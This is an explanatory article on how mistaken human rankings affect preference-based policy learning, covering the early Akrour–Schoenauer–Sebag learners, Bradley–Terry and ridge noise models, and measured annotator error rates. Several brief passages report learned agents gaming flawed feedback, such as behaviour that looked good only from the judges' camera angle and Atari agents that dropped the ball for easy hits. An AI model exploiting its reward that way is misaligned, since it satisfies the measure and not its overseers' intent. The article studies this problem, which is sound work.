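# How noisy expert rankings affect preference-based policy learning, compared with noisy demonstrations and noisy evolutionary search

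## What are the three ways of learning a policy, and what counts as noise in each?

In preference-based policy learning, a machine learns how to act from a person's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error from a numerical reward, and it exists largely because such rewards are hard to write down. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits two groups with introducing it independently in 2011. Under the newer name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same idea now helps to train large language models. People make mistakes in these judgements, and the machine learns from the mistakes too. Learning from demonstrations and evolutionary search, two other ways of learning a policy, have their own errors.

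A small wheeled robot, for example, has to reach a docking point and plug itself in. Its state at any moment includes its position, its heading and its distance from the walls. It takes an action, such as setting a speed for each wheel, and ends up in a new state. A policy is the rule that picks the action from the state, often a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A trajectory is one attempt at docking, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. The robot's owner gives a successful dock 10 points and subtracts 0.1 points for each second it takes, so a run that docks in 20 seconds earns 8 points and one that takes 30 seconds earns 7. A policy's return is the average total it earns per run, over all the places the robot might start and all the ways its wheels might slip. The owner knows what she wants but has never written down this scoring rule.

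### Comparisons, demonstrations and scores

To learn from comparisons, the robot shows the owner two of its own runs and she says which is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that much later work builds on. A person watches pairs of clips from the policy's trajectories, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls a tie or declines to answer. A program then fits a reward model, a function that scores each state and action, so that the clips people chose tend to get higher totals than the clips they rejected. Meanwhile, the policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. The owner only judges clips, so she doesn't need to be able to drive the robot. This was the method's early attraction. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) developed *APRIL* with swarms of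 robots in mind, where an expert can hardly write a reward or show the behaviour but can still tell a better attempt from a worse one.

With demonstrations, the owner takes the controls and docks the robot herself a few times. Behavioural cloning uses the recorded states and actions to train the policy to do what she did in each state, without inferring why she did it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain her actions. In the form that Akrour and colleagues describe, the learner starts with features of each state, such as speed or distance to the wall. It looks for weights on those features that make the owner's run score higher than every run the learner has produced so far, trains a new policy on the resulting reward, and repeats. Kaufmann and colleagues list the usual criticisms of IRL: many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations, the learner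 struggles to outperform its teacher, and people often do not act the way they would like a machine to act.

An evolution strategy needs only a score for each attempt. It starts from one setting of the policy's parameters, makes perhaps twenty variants by adding random numbers, and lets each variant try to dock. It then uses the few with the best scores to set the next starting point, and repeats. CMA-ES, a common version, also learns which directions of change in the parameters tend to improve the score. The person supplies the scoring rule in advance or, in interactive versions, watches the runs and scores them. Like learning from comparisons, CMA-ES uses only the order of the scores within each batch, so a wrong score does harm only when it changes that order.

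Error enters each method at a different place. A comparison can be wrong only by being reversed. A demonstration can go wrong at every step, since the person steering may oversteer, hesitate or clip the door frame, and the recording doesn't distinguish these actions from the good ones. An evolution strategy receives a score that may be too high or too low because the start was lucky, a sensor misread, or the person scoring the run had stopped paying attention. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulates several kinds of imperfect feedback. For demonstrations, it adds random amounts to the recorded states and actions, in proportion to how much those quantities vary in the data. For comparisons, it adds noise to the rewards before comparing them, so an answer flips only where the noise outweighs the gap between the rewards. No natural unit measures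 both flipped answers and unsteady steering, so researchers who compare the methods' tolerance for noise have to choose one.

Luck also affects comparisons. A policy that usually takes 30 seconds to dock may once do it in 20, and an owner who prefers that run gives a misleading hint about the policy. Ranking noise means comparisons that disagree with the order her true goal gives the two trajectories, so her answer, which matches that order, is not noise.

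### Two models of a fallible judge

The simplest model of a judge who makes mistakes is a uniform flip. Whatever the pair, the answer comes out reversed with the same probability, the flip rate ε:

P(wrong answer) = ε

The other standard model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, makes the chance of a mistake depend on how far apart the two options are. If R(A) and R(B) are the true returns of two trajectories, then

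P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (R(A) − R(B))))

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the judge picks either option with equal probability, and as β grows towards infinity, the probability that she picks the one with the higher reward approaches 1. Kaufmann and colleagues interpret the formula as describing a judge who perceives each option's value with some random error and picks whichever looks larger. The formula is exact if those errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve.

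Suppose the owner compares the 20-second run, worth 8 points, with the 30-second run, worth 7. With β = 1, she prefers the faster run with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73.1%, and gets it wrong 26.9% of the time. Under uniform flips, she gets it wrong with probability ε, regardless of the ten-second difference. The table shows the 20-second run compared with four other runs, 100 times each, with ε set to 0.193 so that the two models make the same number of mistakes overall.

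| Rival run | Gap in return | Wrong answers per 100, Bradley–Terry (β = 1) | Wrong answers per 100, uniform flips (ε = 0.193) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 0.2 | 45.0 | 19.3 |
| 30 seconds | 1 | 26.9 | 19.3 |
| 50 seconds | 3 | 4.7 | 19.3 |
| 70 seconds | 5 | 0.7 | 19.3 |

Both judges give about 77 wrong answers in 400. The Bradley–Terry judge makes 93% of hers on the two closest pairs, and well over half on the near tie alone, where the runs differ by two seconds. Summed over all wrong answers, the chosen runs fall short of the better ones by about 53 points for her and 178 for the judge with uniform flips. So a flip rate reported without the gaps between runs leaves out much about how serious the errors are.

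The meaning of a β value depends on the scale of the reward. If docking earned 100 points and each second subtracted 1, the same owner would need a β of 0.1.

Real judges probably fall somewhere between the models, and how often they err has to be measured. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula but assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make some errors even when the gap is extreme. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so under this assumption the error rate can't fall below 5%. On the 70-second pair in the table, errors would rise from 0.7 to 5.6 per 100. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based learners, simulates a judge that draws an answer from the Bradley–Terry formula and then reverses it with probability ε, though its tests switch on only one fault at a time. The first robot experiments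 used another model, ridge noise, which the next section explains.

The same mathematics covers demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a comparison as a noisy choice between two trajectories and a demonstration as a noisy choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced:

P(demonstration D) = exp(β · R(D)) / (sum of exp(β · R(T)) over every possible trajectory T)

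This is the Boltzmann model, and with only two options it reduces to Bradley–Terry. If the five runs above were the only ones the owner could drive, at β = 1 she would drive the 20-second run about 45% of the time. She actually has thousands of runs to choose from, so any single one is much less likely. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) applies the model to each action rather than to a whole trajectory, because a person cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance when outcomes are partly random.

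### Random error, bias and disagreement

Both models describe random error, which averages out over repeated answers. If a judge with a 20% flip rate answers the same question three times independently, the majority answer is wrong about 10% of the time. More answers lower that figure further, as long as the flip rate ε is below one half.

Collecting more answers averages out random noise but not systematic bias. The synthetic experiment in *ABC-Align* (2026) includes both kinds of error, with a true reward that is a weighted sum of 20 features. One judge compares two items by their difference in true reward plus fresh random noise each time, while the other uses weights shifted in a fixed wrong direction. With more answers, the learner's estimate approaches the true weights under the noisy judge, but under the biased judge the learner grows more confident in the wrong ones.

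*B-Pref*, by Lee and colleagues, includes a judge with a short-sighted bias, who gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it, so that something 20 steps before the end of a clip has about 12% of the weight of the final moment. If this judge were rating the docking robot, they would forgive a scrape along the wall as long as the last second looked neat. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a learner that found behaviour that looked good only from the human judges' camera angle. Only some biases can be treated as plain unreliability. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated biased demonstrators, fitting β to the data helped with short-sighted ones but not with optimists, who plan as if good outcomes were likelier than they are.

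Disagreement among annotators is an unreliable measure of error. Annotators may all agree on an answer and all be mistaken, as *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, points out. They may also disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word noise for disagreement that comes from causes such as inattention and unclear instructions, and treats disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs and experience as information worth keeping. Suppose 60 of 100 owners prefer a fast, rough dock, 40 prefer a slow, gentle one, and all of them answer accurately according to their own preferences. Measured against the majority, their pooled answers would appear to have a flip rate of 40%. A Bradley–Terry fit with β = 1 would put the two runs only 0.4 points apart, close to a tie, even though perhaps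 no owner considers them nearly equal.

The idea of ranking noise assumes a true goal that an answer can contradict. But Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that the wording and order of the questions help shape them. Simulations avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the goal. With real people, the flip rate always depends on someone's decision about what the right answer was.

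### Three measures of harm

The flip rate describes the judge. For the harm to what the machine learns, researchers use several yardsticks, and these can disagree badly.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs the reward model orders correctly. Reward error is the distance between the learned scores and the true ones, usually the average squared difference. Regret is the true return lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one. For example, if the best policy earns 8 points on average and the learned policy earns 6.5, the regret is 1.5. The robot's owner cares about regret, but accuracy is far easier to measure because it needs only a set of judged pairs and no training run.

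A large reward error may be harmless. Suppose the reward model adds 50 points to every run that starts in the kitchen. The robot cannot choose where it starts, and the bonus cancels when we compare two runs from the same start. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis around terms like this bonus, which depend on the situation but not on the action and so leave the best action unchanged. Multiplying every score by ten is another example. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses such a rescaling to show that a model can order every pair correctly and still have an arbitrarily large squared error.

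Conversely, they prove that a reward model with a tiny squared error can misorder at least 20% of pairs. In their example, a tenth of all runs are excellent, the rest are almost equal to one another, and the model adds or subtracts a tiny random amount each time it scores a run. Those amounts are enough to scramble the near ties.

The gap between accuracy and regret matters most for ranking noise. It arises because accuracy is averaged over typical pairs, while training pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highest. For example, a reward model could give the same top score to every dock under 25 seconds, including the rare ones in which the robot rams the charger and breaks it. Random pairs rarely include a ramming, so accuracy stays close to perfect, but nothing in the scores keeps the policy from ramming every time. Sriraman and Block use a similar construction to prove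 that if rewards are unbounded, an arbitrarily small pairwise error is compatible with arbitrarily large regret. If rewards are bounded, regret cannot exceed the range of the reward.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can rank every pair of behaviours correctly and still train a policy slowly. This happens when it gives nearly equal scores to the behaviours the policy currently produces, which leaves training with almost no gradient to follow. The time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance of the scores, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the minimum time tenfold. A policy that stops training on schedule is then left with regret even though every ranking was correct.

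A reward model's accuracy predicts the regret of the resulting policy, but only loosely. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models for a language model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true goal for the other nine, then compared the accuracy of those nine with the share of the possible improvement that the resulting policies achieved. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the policy only picked the best-scored of several answers, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning, a more aggressive method that changes the language model itself. Reward models of similar accuracy produced policies with quite different regret.

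## What did the first preference-based learners show about mistaken rankings?

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, of Université Paris-Sud, were one of the two groups that introduced preference-based learning in 2011. Their first two learners assumed that the expert's rankings were correct. When they moved from simulation to a real robot, they found that they themselves ranked some runs wrongly, and the learners in their 2013 and 2014 papers allowed for such mistakes. The experiments are small, and most use a program as the expert. They still show that a person's error rate depends partly on the learner, because the learner picks the pairs the person judges, and a flip rate alone hides this dependence.

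### The loop of 2011

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) described a four-step loop called PPL. The robot runs a policy in front of the expert. The expert ranks it against the policies she has already seen. A program fits a reward model, which the paper calls a policy return estimate, to that ranking. The robot then searches for a policy that the reward model scores highly and shows it to the expert next.

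The reward model works on the robot's behaviour and ignores the policy's parameters. A tiny change in a neural network's weights can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, which changes everything it does afterwards, so two similar sets of parameters may behave nothing alike. PPL therefore groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, called sensorimotor states, and describes each trajectory by the share of time the robot spends in each one. If u is that list of shares, the score is a weighted sum, w · u. To find the weights w, PPL uses a ranking support vector machine, which solves this problem:

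minimise ½‖w‖² + C · (sum of all ξ)

subject to w · u(better) − w · u(worse) ≥ 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0, for every comparison

The better trajectory should outscore the worse one by at least 1, with weights as small as possible. Each comparison has its own slack ξ, the amount by which it falls short of that margin, and the constant C sets how heavily slack is penalized.

Suppose the docking robot has three sensorimotor states: dock in view, wall ahead and open floor. It spends 60%, 10% and 30% of a good run in these states, respectively, and 20%, 30% and 50% of a poor run. If the owner ranks the two runs correctly, the smallest weights that give the full margin are about +1.7 for having the dock in view and −0.8 for each of the other two states. If she ranks them incorrectly, all the signs flip, and the robot learns to look away from the dock. At C = 100, the weights satisfy her mistaken ranking by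 the full margin. At C = 1, they satisfy it by only about a quarter of that margin, which makes the mistake easier for later answers to correct, but the signs are still wrong.

An evolution strategy searches for the next policy. It makes seven random variants of the current policy, runs each on the robot, and keeps the one with the highest total of the reward model's score and a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour. In the main test it did this ten times between questions to the expert, so the robot tried about 70 variants on its own for each policy it showed.

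That test took place in a simulated maze. The robot had eight infrared sensors with a range of 6 cm, so every spot far from a wall looked the same to it. PPL reached the far end after showing the expert 39 policies on average. An evolution strategy with no reward model, which showed its variants directly to the expert, needed 140. PPL was about ten times as fast in a harder task, where two robots had to explore an arena while staying close to each other. Both averages cover 41 runs. Akrour and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward model, which filters out unpromising policies before the expert sees them.

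The expert in these tests was a program that never made a mistake. In the maze it preferred whichever policy came closer to the goal or reached it sooner, and it called a tie when the difference was under 50 units of distance or 50 time steps. The difference between 39 and 140 therefore measures how much effort a reward model saves an expert who is always right. An expert who made mistakes would mislead both learners, but the tests don't show which would be affected more. PPL has one weakness here, because it ranks every new policy against all the earlier ones. A ranking of 39 policies implies 741 pairwise comparisons, and an expert who puts the newest policy first when it belongs tenth gets nine of them wrong with a single mistake.

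### APRIL, inverse reinforcement learning and CMA-ES

A year later, Akrour and colleagues changed how the robot decides what to show. APRIL asks the expert only whether a new trajectory beats the best one so far, which yields a single bit of information. To make that bit count, it considers all the weights w that agree with every answer to date, and gives each candidate trajectory u this score:

EUS(u) = average over those w of max(w · u, w · u(best so far))

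EUS, or expected utility of selection, is the expected value of whichever of the two trajectories the expert picks. A near copy of the best trajectory doesn't raise this value, and neither does a trajectory that looks bad under all the weights. The highest-scoring trajectories are those that could plausibly turn out much better than the current best. Averaging exactly over many weights would take too long, so APRIL divides the weights into those that favour the new trajectory and those that don't, and uses one central set of weights to represent each group.

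The three researchers then compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning and CMA-ES on two simulated problems. In the cancer-treatment problem, a policy sets a drug dose every month for a year. The drug shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and the simulated expert prefers the trajectory that ends with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. In the mountain-car problem, a car must build momentum to get over a hill. The expert prefers the trajectory that reaches the top sooner or, if neither does, the one that gets closer. The table gives the number of rounds each method needed, averaged over 101 runs.

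| Problem | Policy parameters | IRL | APRIL | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | 397 | 2 | about 15 | remained far from the target |
| Mountain car | 37 | 7 | about 15 | never caught up |

IRL had a large advantage because it started with an expert trajectory at least as good as anything the learner could produce. The cancer problem also suits IRL. The researchers tentatively explain that a good treatment spends much of the year at zero tumour and zero toxicity, so IRL gives that state the highest weight almost at once. In the mountain car problem, the run stops at the top, so the top never appears in the description of a trajectory, and IRL has to infer the goal from negative weights on everything else. APRIL matched IRL's performance on both problems with only about 15 yes-or-no answers.

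The result for CMA-ES mostly reflects the budget, which counts only the trajectories that the expert sees. By its usual default rule, CMA-ES makes 21 variants per batch for a policy with 397 parameters, so after 15 trajectories it would not have finished its first batch. APRIL can try out candidates between questions, and those runs don't count. In the cancer problem, it ran each candidate 11 times before scoring it. Counting this way measures the expert's effort fairly, but it shows little about how well either method handles noise.

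### Noise in the patient, none in the judge

The cancer results come in four noise levels, 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, which are the standard deviations of a random shock to the patient's tumour size and toxicity each month. If the shocks simply added up, the sum of twelve at the highest level would have a standard deviation of about 0.7, compared with a starting tumour size of 1.3. A good treatment plan could therefore lose to a bad one when its patient was unlucky, but this is not ranking noise, because the simulated expert looked at how each patient ended up and always ranked the two outcomes correctly. IRL's demonstrations had no errors either, so the experiment compares three methods under error-free expert feedback, and the random shocks are the only noise.

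APRIL would also have had trouble detecting a mistaken answer. It considers only weights that agree with every answer, which assumes such weights exist. In a footnote, Akrour and colleagues concede that real preferences are likely to be noisy, but argue that the answers will always be few compared with the sensorimotor states, so some weights will fit them all. That is probably true, and it is why a mistake can go undetected. With 20 answers and several hundred adjustable weights, a program can nearly always find weights that satisfy all 20, whichever way each answer went. The support vector machine allows slack in principle, but the experiments set C to 100, which penalizes slack heavily.

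The format of the questions makes contradictions rarer still. Each question compares a new trajectory with the best so far, so the expert never sees the same pair twice, and her answers can never form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A mistaken answer therefore looks just like a correct one. Once APRIL accepts it, the weights that match her true goal are ruled out. If she mistakenly preferred a worse new trajectory, that trajectory also becomes the standard for the next question. The paper leaves APRIL's robustness to ranking noise to future work.

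### A judge who errs only on close calls

After working with a real robot, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag concluded in *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (2013) that they could not assume the expert's rankings were flawless, and introduced MAY, a learner designed to allow for mistakes. Their *Interactive Robot Education* (2013) developed the mathematics more fully for a closely related method, Interactive Bayesian Policy Search (IBPS). *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) extended the tests to more tasks.

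All three papers use the ridge noise model. Let z be the true reward of trajectory A minus that of trajectory B. The expert has a threshold δ, and when the gap is wider than δ she never errs. For narrower gaps,

P(A preferred to B) = ½ + z / (2δ)

so her accuracy falls in a straight line from certainty at the threshold to a coin toss at an exact tie.

The learner does not know δ, so it assumes that every value between 0 and a maximum M is equally likely, and that the expert may have a different δ each time she answers. If it assumed a fixed δ, a single mistake on a wide gap would imply a large δ, and the learner would have to discount all her other answers. A variable δ also allows for experts who change their minds or several people taking turns. However, the learner may take longer to work out what a consistent expert wants.

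To get the chance of each answer, the learner averages over the possible thresholds. For a positive gap z below M, the threshold is narrower than the gap with probability z/M, and in that case the answer is certainly right. Over the remaining thresholds, the learner averages the straight line, which produces a logarithm. The two parts add up to

P(A preferred to B) = ½ + (z / 2M) · (1 + ln(M / |z|))

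The same formula holds for negative gaps, and once the gap reaches M, the learner treats the answer as certain. The next table applies both versions to the earlier docking runs, with δ = 2 in one column and M = 4 in the other so that the average threshold is the same.

| Gap in return | Wrong per 100, Bradley–Terry (β = 1) | Wrong per 100, ridge (δ = 2) | Wrong per 100, ridge averaged over δ (M = 4) |
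|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 25.0 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The ridge model behaves much like Bradley–Terry on close pairs. When the gap is wide, a ridge judge never ranks the pair wrongly, while a Bradley–Terry judge occasionally does. The researchers chose the ridge model for convenience. It lets them average over δ exactly, and M is easier to set than an abstract noise parameter because it is in the same units as the reward.

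The learner begins with all directions of w equally likely. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every w by the chance that an expert with those weights would have given that answer:

p(w | all answers) ∝ product of P(answer | w) over all answers

Suppose M is 4 and the owner errs on a pair with a true gap of 1. That answer had a 20% chance under her true weights and an 80% chance under weights that imply the opposite gap, −1. Her mistake shifts the odds by a factor of about four toward the opposite weights, and one correct answer on a similar pair shifts them back. Under APRIL, the same mistake would have ruled out her true weights. The new learners rule them out only when she misjudges a gap of at least M, so M has to exceed the widest gap that an expert might misjudge.

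MAY also accepts a third answer, that the new trajectory is neither better nor worse than the old one. It then records the comparison in both directions, which favours weights that give the two trajectories equal scores. The researchers added this option because in some comparisons on the real robot both trajectories were equally unsatisfactory, and a forced choice would have been nearly random.

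Mistakes also affect the choice of question, because the expert may pick the worse of two trajectories. Her expected loss is the gap between them multiplied by the chance of a mistake. This loss is small when the gap is narrow, because either choice will do, and when it is wide, because she rarely errs. It peaks at about 5% of M (more exactly, M/19.6), when the gap is about 28% of M and she errs 18% of the time. Akrour and colleagues use this to show that the question with the highest expected utility of selection comes within M/19.6 of the best possible one, even when the expert is fallible. The learner can therefore choose its questions as if the expert never erred, which saves a great deal of computation, and account for her mistakes only when it updates the weights.

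With M = 4, the loss is at most 0.2 points in the docking example. But the guarantee covers only the expected value of a single question, one step ahead, and only if the expert follows the ridge model. It does not limit the regret of the final policy after a series of mistakes.

### One mistake on a real robot

The docking robot in the running example has a real counterpart, an e-puck (a small wheeled robot with a camera) that Akrour and colleagues taught to drive up to another robot that stood still with its lights on. A program reduced the camera image to one of 16 states, 15 for the combinations of five distances and three directions and one for when nothing was in sight. After the e-puck had driven for 80 time steps, the expert covered its front sensors to say "better", its back sensors to say "worse" or its side sensors to say "neither", and carried it back to the start. The researchers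 served as the experts.

In all five runs, the robot had learned to reach the target by the expert's fifth answer. In one run, the expert mistakenly preferred a trajectory that had spent much less time at the target. The weight on "nothing in sight" then rose above all the others, and the best policy under those weights led the robot astray. The robot recovered one round later. The papers place this mistake at the third answer but also attribute a dip in average performance at the sixth step to an expert error, so the expert may have made two mistakes, or the papers may count rounds in two ways.

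The kind of mistake may help explain the quick recovery. When a robot turns its back on the target, the comparison is easy, so the expert's next answer was very likely to be right. A subtler mistake, such as one that made the robot stop slightly short of the target, might have lasted longer. The researchers also describe the task as easy, since the robot can reach the target without ever losing sight of it. Five runs with about seven answers each can show that recovery is possible, but not how the learner would cope with an expert who errs often.

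In simulation, MAY sometimes failed even though the simulated expert answered every question correctly by its own criterion. The task was to reach a goal in a grid of 25 squares, and after 60 answers a quarter of the 41 runs had still not learned to do so. The researchers attributed this partly to their approximation, which tracked too few candidate weights. They also suspected the expert's criterion, which favoured the trajectory that reached the goal first. It gave no credit for staying there, which the researchers also wanted, so the robot kept leaving the goal to explore.

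### Distrust makes the expert worse

For IBPS, Akrour and colleagues improved the approximation and returned to the 25-square grid with a simulated expert who makes mistakes. The robot started in the centre and had to reach the top right corner, where the true reward was 1, and ½ or less everywhere else. Half of its moves failed at random. The experiment varied ME, the largest threshold the expert can have, and MA, the largest threshold allowed in the learner's model of the expert. A higher ME means a less reliable expert. Both took the values ¼, ½ and 1, and MA was never below ME, which left six combinations with 21 runs each.

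The expert's actual reliability affected the speed of learning more than the learner's estimate of it. The robot learned faster with a more reliable expert (ME = ¼) whom the learner badly underrated (MA = 1) than with a less reliable expert (ME = ½) whom the learner judged correctly.

Surprisingly, the same simulated expert (ME = ¼) made more mistakes with a learner that assumed MA = 1 than with one that assumed MA = ¼.

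The ridge formula helps explain how this can happen. An expert with ME = ¼ misjudges 36% of pairs with a gap of 0.02, 12% with a gap of 0.1, and 1% with a gap of 0.2. Her error rate therefore depends heavily on which pairs the learner chooses to show her. If the learner assumes MA = ¼, a correct answer on a pair with a gap of 0.1 shifts the odds by about 7.6 to 1 in favour of her true weights over weights that imply the opposite gap. If it assumes MA = 1, the same answer shifts the odds by only 2 to 1. A learner that assumes MA = 1 therefore needs about three such answers to learn what a learner that assumes MA = ¼ learns from one.

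Meanwhile, the learner keeps showing her poor trajectories. These are hard to rank because none gets near the goal, so she makes more mistakes, which slow the learner further. A learner that rightly trusts her improves sooner and shows her clearer differences, so she makes fewer errors. In those runs, her error rate fell faster than linearly. Akrour and colleagues, who report the same experiment, describe this as a cumulative advantage or disadvantage and stress the importance of a good start. They infer the mechanism from the learning and error curves. A direct check would compare how much the trajectories differed within the pairs that each learner showed.

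Trajectories become hard to rank again at the end of training, when all of them are good. Mistakes at that stage should matter less, since the wrong choice is almost as good as the right one. An early mistake between two poor trajectories also loses little reward directly, but it can send the search in the wrong direction while the learner has hardly any other rankings to learn from.

The experiment included only learners that judged the expert's reliability correctly or underestimated it, so it doesn't show that a learner should assume people are reliable. Overestimating her reliability may well be worse. If a learner assumes MA = ¼ and the expert errs on a pair with a gap of 0.3, the formula gives that answer zero probability under her true weights. The learner then discards the true weights for good, just as APRIL would. The simulated expert also made her mistakes according to the formula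 the learner assumed, with only the size of M in doubt, and real people may not. An expert who sometimes misjudges an obvious pair, as under uniform flips, would violate that formula in the most damaging way, by giving answers it treats as impossible.

How much noise matters also depends on the task. When Akrour and colleagues simulated balancing a pole on a moving cart, learning took an average of two answers over 48 runs, whatever the values of ME and MA. With so few questions, there is little time for a vicious circle to develop. Riding a simulated bicycle took about 15 answers at the lowest noise setting, and learning slowed gradually as noise increased. For the bicycle, they used CMA-ES, which had lost the 2012 comparison, to search for policies that scored well on the learned reward. It could test as many variants as it needed this way without asking the expert. They also taught Nao,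 a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, to reach a target posture such as a raised hand. This took 10 answers when they described its posture with 13 states and 24 answers with 20 states, averaged over only five runs.

### The same effect with neural networks

Few learners in the following years built on this. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists ignoring the randomness in the expert's answers as one of two common simplifications in the field. Learners also needed much more feedback as they moved to deep neural networks. *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (Akrour, 2024) estimates that they need 500 or more judgements, compared with a few dozen for the early systems. Many of these learners choose questions more simply, by drawing pairs at random from the current policy's recent trajectories. Those trajectories tend to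 look alike because they all come from one policy, and Akrour asked whether people would find such pairs hard to rank.

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) tested a remedy in *PB²*, training three policies at once with a shared reward model. One policy maximises only the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for visiting states that set them apart, as long as they score at least 90% as high as the first. The judge then compares trajectories from different policies, which should be easier to tell apart.

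The judge was again a program, which preferred the trajectory with the higher true return but answered at random when the two returns were too close. In one task, a simulated two-legged figure had to learn to walk. When the judge guessed on all pairs whose returns differed by less than 10%, PB² reached a return of about 750. QPA, which draws its questions from a single current policy, reached about 400, and PEBBLE, which also draws on older trajectories, reached about 350. With a perfect judge, PB² and QPA performed about equally well, so the advantage of PB² over QPA appeared when the judge guessed on near ties. This fits the 2013 explanation that a learner can reduce a judge's mistakes by asking better questions.

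In a control experiment, Driss and colleagues trained several policies without the bonus and gave each its own version of the reward model, in the hope that the policies would behave differently. They ended up much alike, and the results were close to QPA's. This suggests that extra policies help only if they behave differently enough for the judge to tell them apart. All of these averages cover ten runs.

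PB² reduces the number of wrong answers by avoiding near ties, but it does not identify which answers are wrong. Avoiding near ties can help only if people make most of their mistakes there, as the simulated judge did by design. Akrour noted that most tests in the field rely on simulated users, and that little is known about how closely these resemble real people.

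## How often do people rank behaviours wrongly, and in what way?

In simulations, the experimenter sets the judge's error rate. Studies of real people report error rates from 5% to 60%. Much of that variation comes from what researchers compare a person's answers with, which can be a known reward, another person's answers, or the same person's answers when a question is repeated.

### Answers checked against a known reward

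People's answers are easy to check in video games because the score provides a reward to compare them with. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games with help from contractors who knew nothing about reinforcement learning. The contractors watched two clips of about 1.7 seconds each and picked one, called a tie or marked the pair as impossible to compare. They made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time.

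Those rates were probably low because the contractors could drop any pair they found too hard and were instructed to judge only the outcome visible in the clips. The game score measures that same outcome, as points won during the clip.

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found a much higher rate. They asked five students from unrelated subjects to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and told them nothing beyond that goal. Nearly 40% of the students' answers contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. Some of these disagreements may be due to flaws in the reward function, because Christiano and colleagues had chosen the backflip in 2017 as an example of a behaviour for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

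The robot still learned to do several backflips in a row from 100 answers, using a learning method that filters out suspicious answers. If 40% of the answers had been reversed at random, all 100 together would have carried about as much information as three error-free answers. The students' mistakes were therefore probably not random, although the robot had also practised varied movements before the first question, which may have helped.

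The highest error rates come from an Adroit task in which a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen to a target angle. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked two existing sets of human comparisons against the task's reward. People's answers contradicted the reward 60% of the time in pen-human, whose clips come from human demonstrations, and 55% of the time in pen-cloned, which adds clips from a policy that imitates those demonstrations.

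Tossing a coin for every pair would contradict the reward only half the time. Chance could explain the 55% if the set is small, since 100 coin tosses give 55 or more wrong answers about 18% of the time. They give 60 or more only about 3% of the time, so in pen-human, at least, people may have been using a standard that consistently differs from the reward.

### What the task reward leaves out

The Atari contractors sometimes ranked clips by a goal other than the game's. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't subtract points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent learned to sometimes drop the ball for an easy hit on the restart. Ibarz and colleagues treat this as a different problem from mislabelling, because the person is answering correctly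 for a different goal.

People may also want exactly what the reward describes but not judge a clip by its total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no points. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape and loses a few points. The first clip has the higher total, but most people would probably prefer the second.

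Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. When actions have predictable results, this is

regret(clip) = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

where V is the most the robot could still earn from a given state.

In one two-second clip, the docking robot starts a second's drive from the dock, fumbles, and docks at the end. In another clip of the same length, it starts 20 seconds away and drives straight towards the dock. The fumbled dock earns 9.8 points and has a regret of 9.9 − (9.8 + 0) = 0.1. The straight drive loses 0.2 points and has a regret of 8 − (−0.2 + 8.2) = 0. An owner who judges how well the robot drove would see almost a tie and lean towards the straight drive. If checked against total reward, that answer would count as a mistake on a pair 10 points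 apart.

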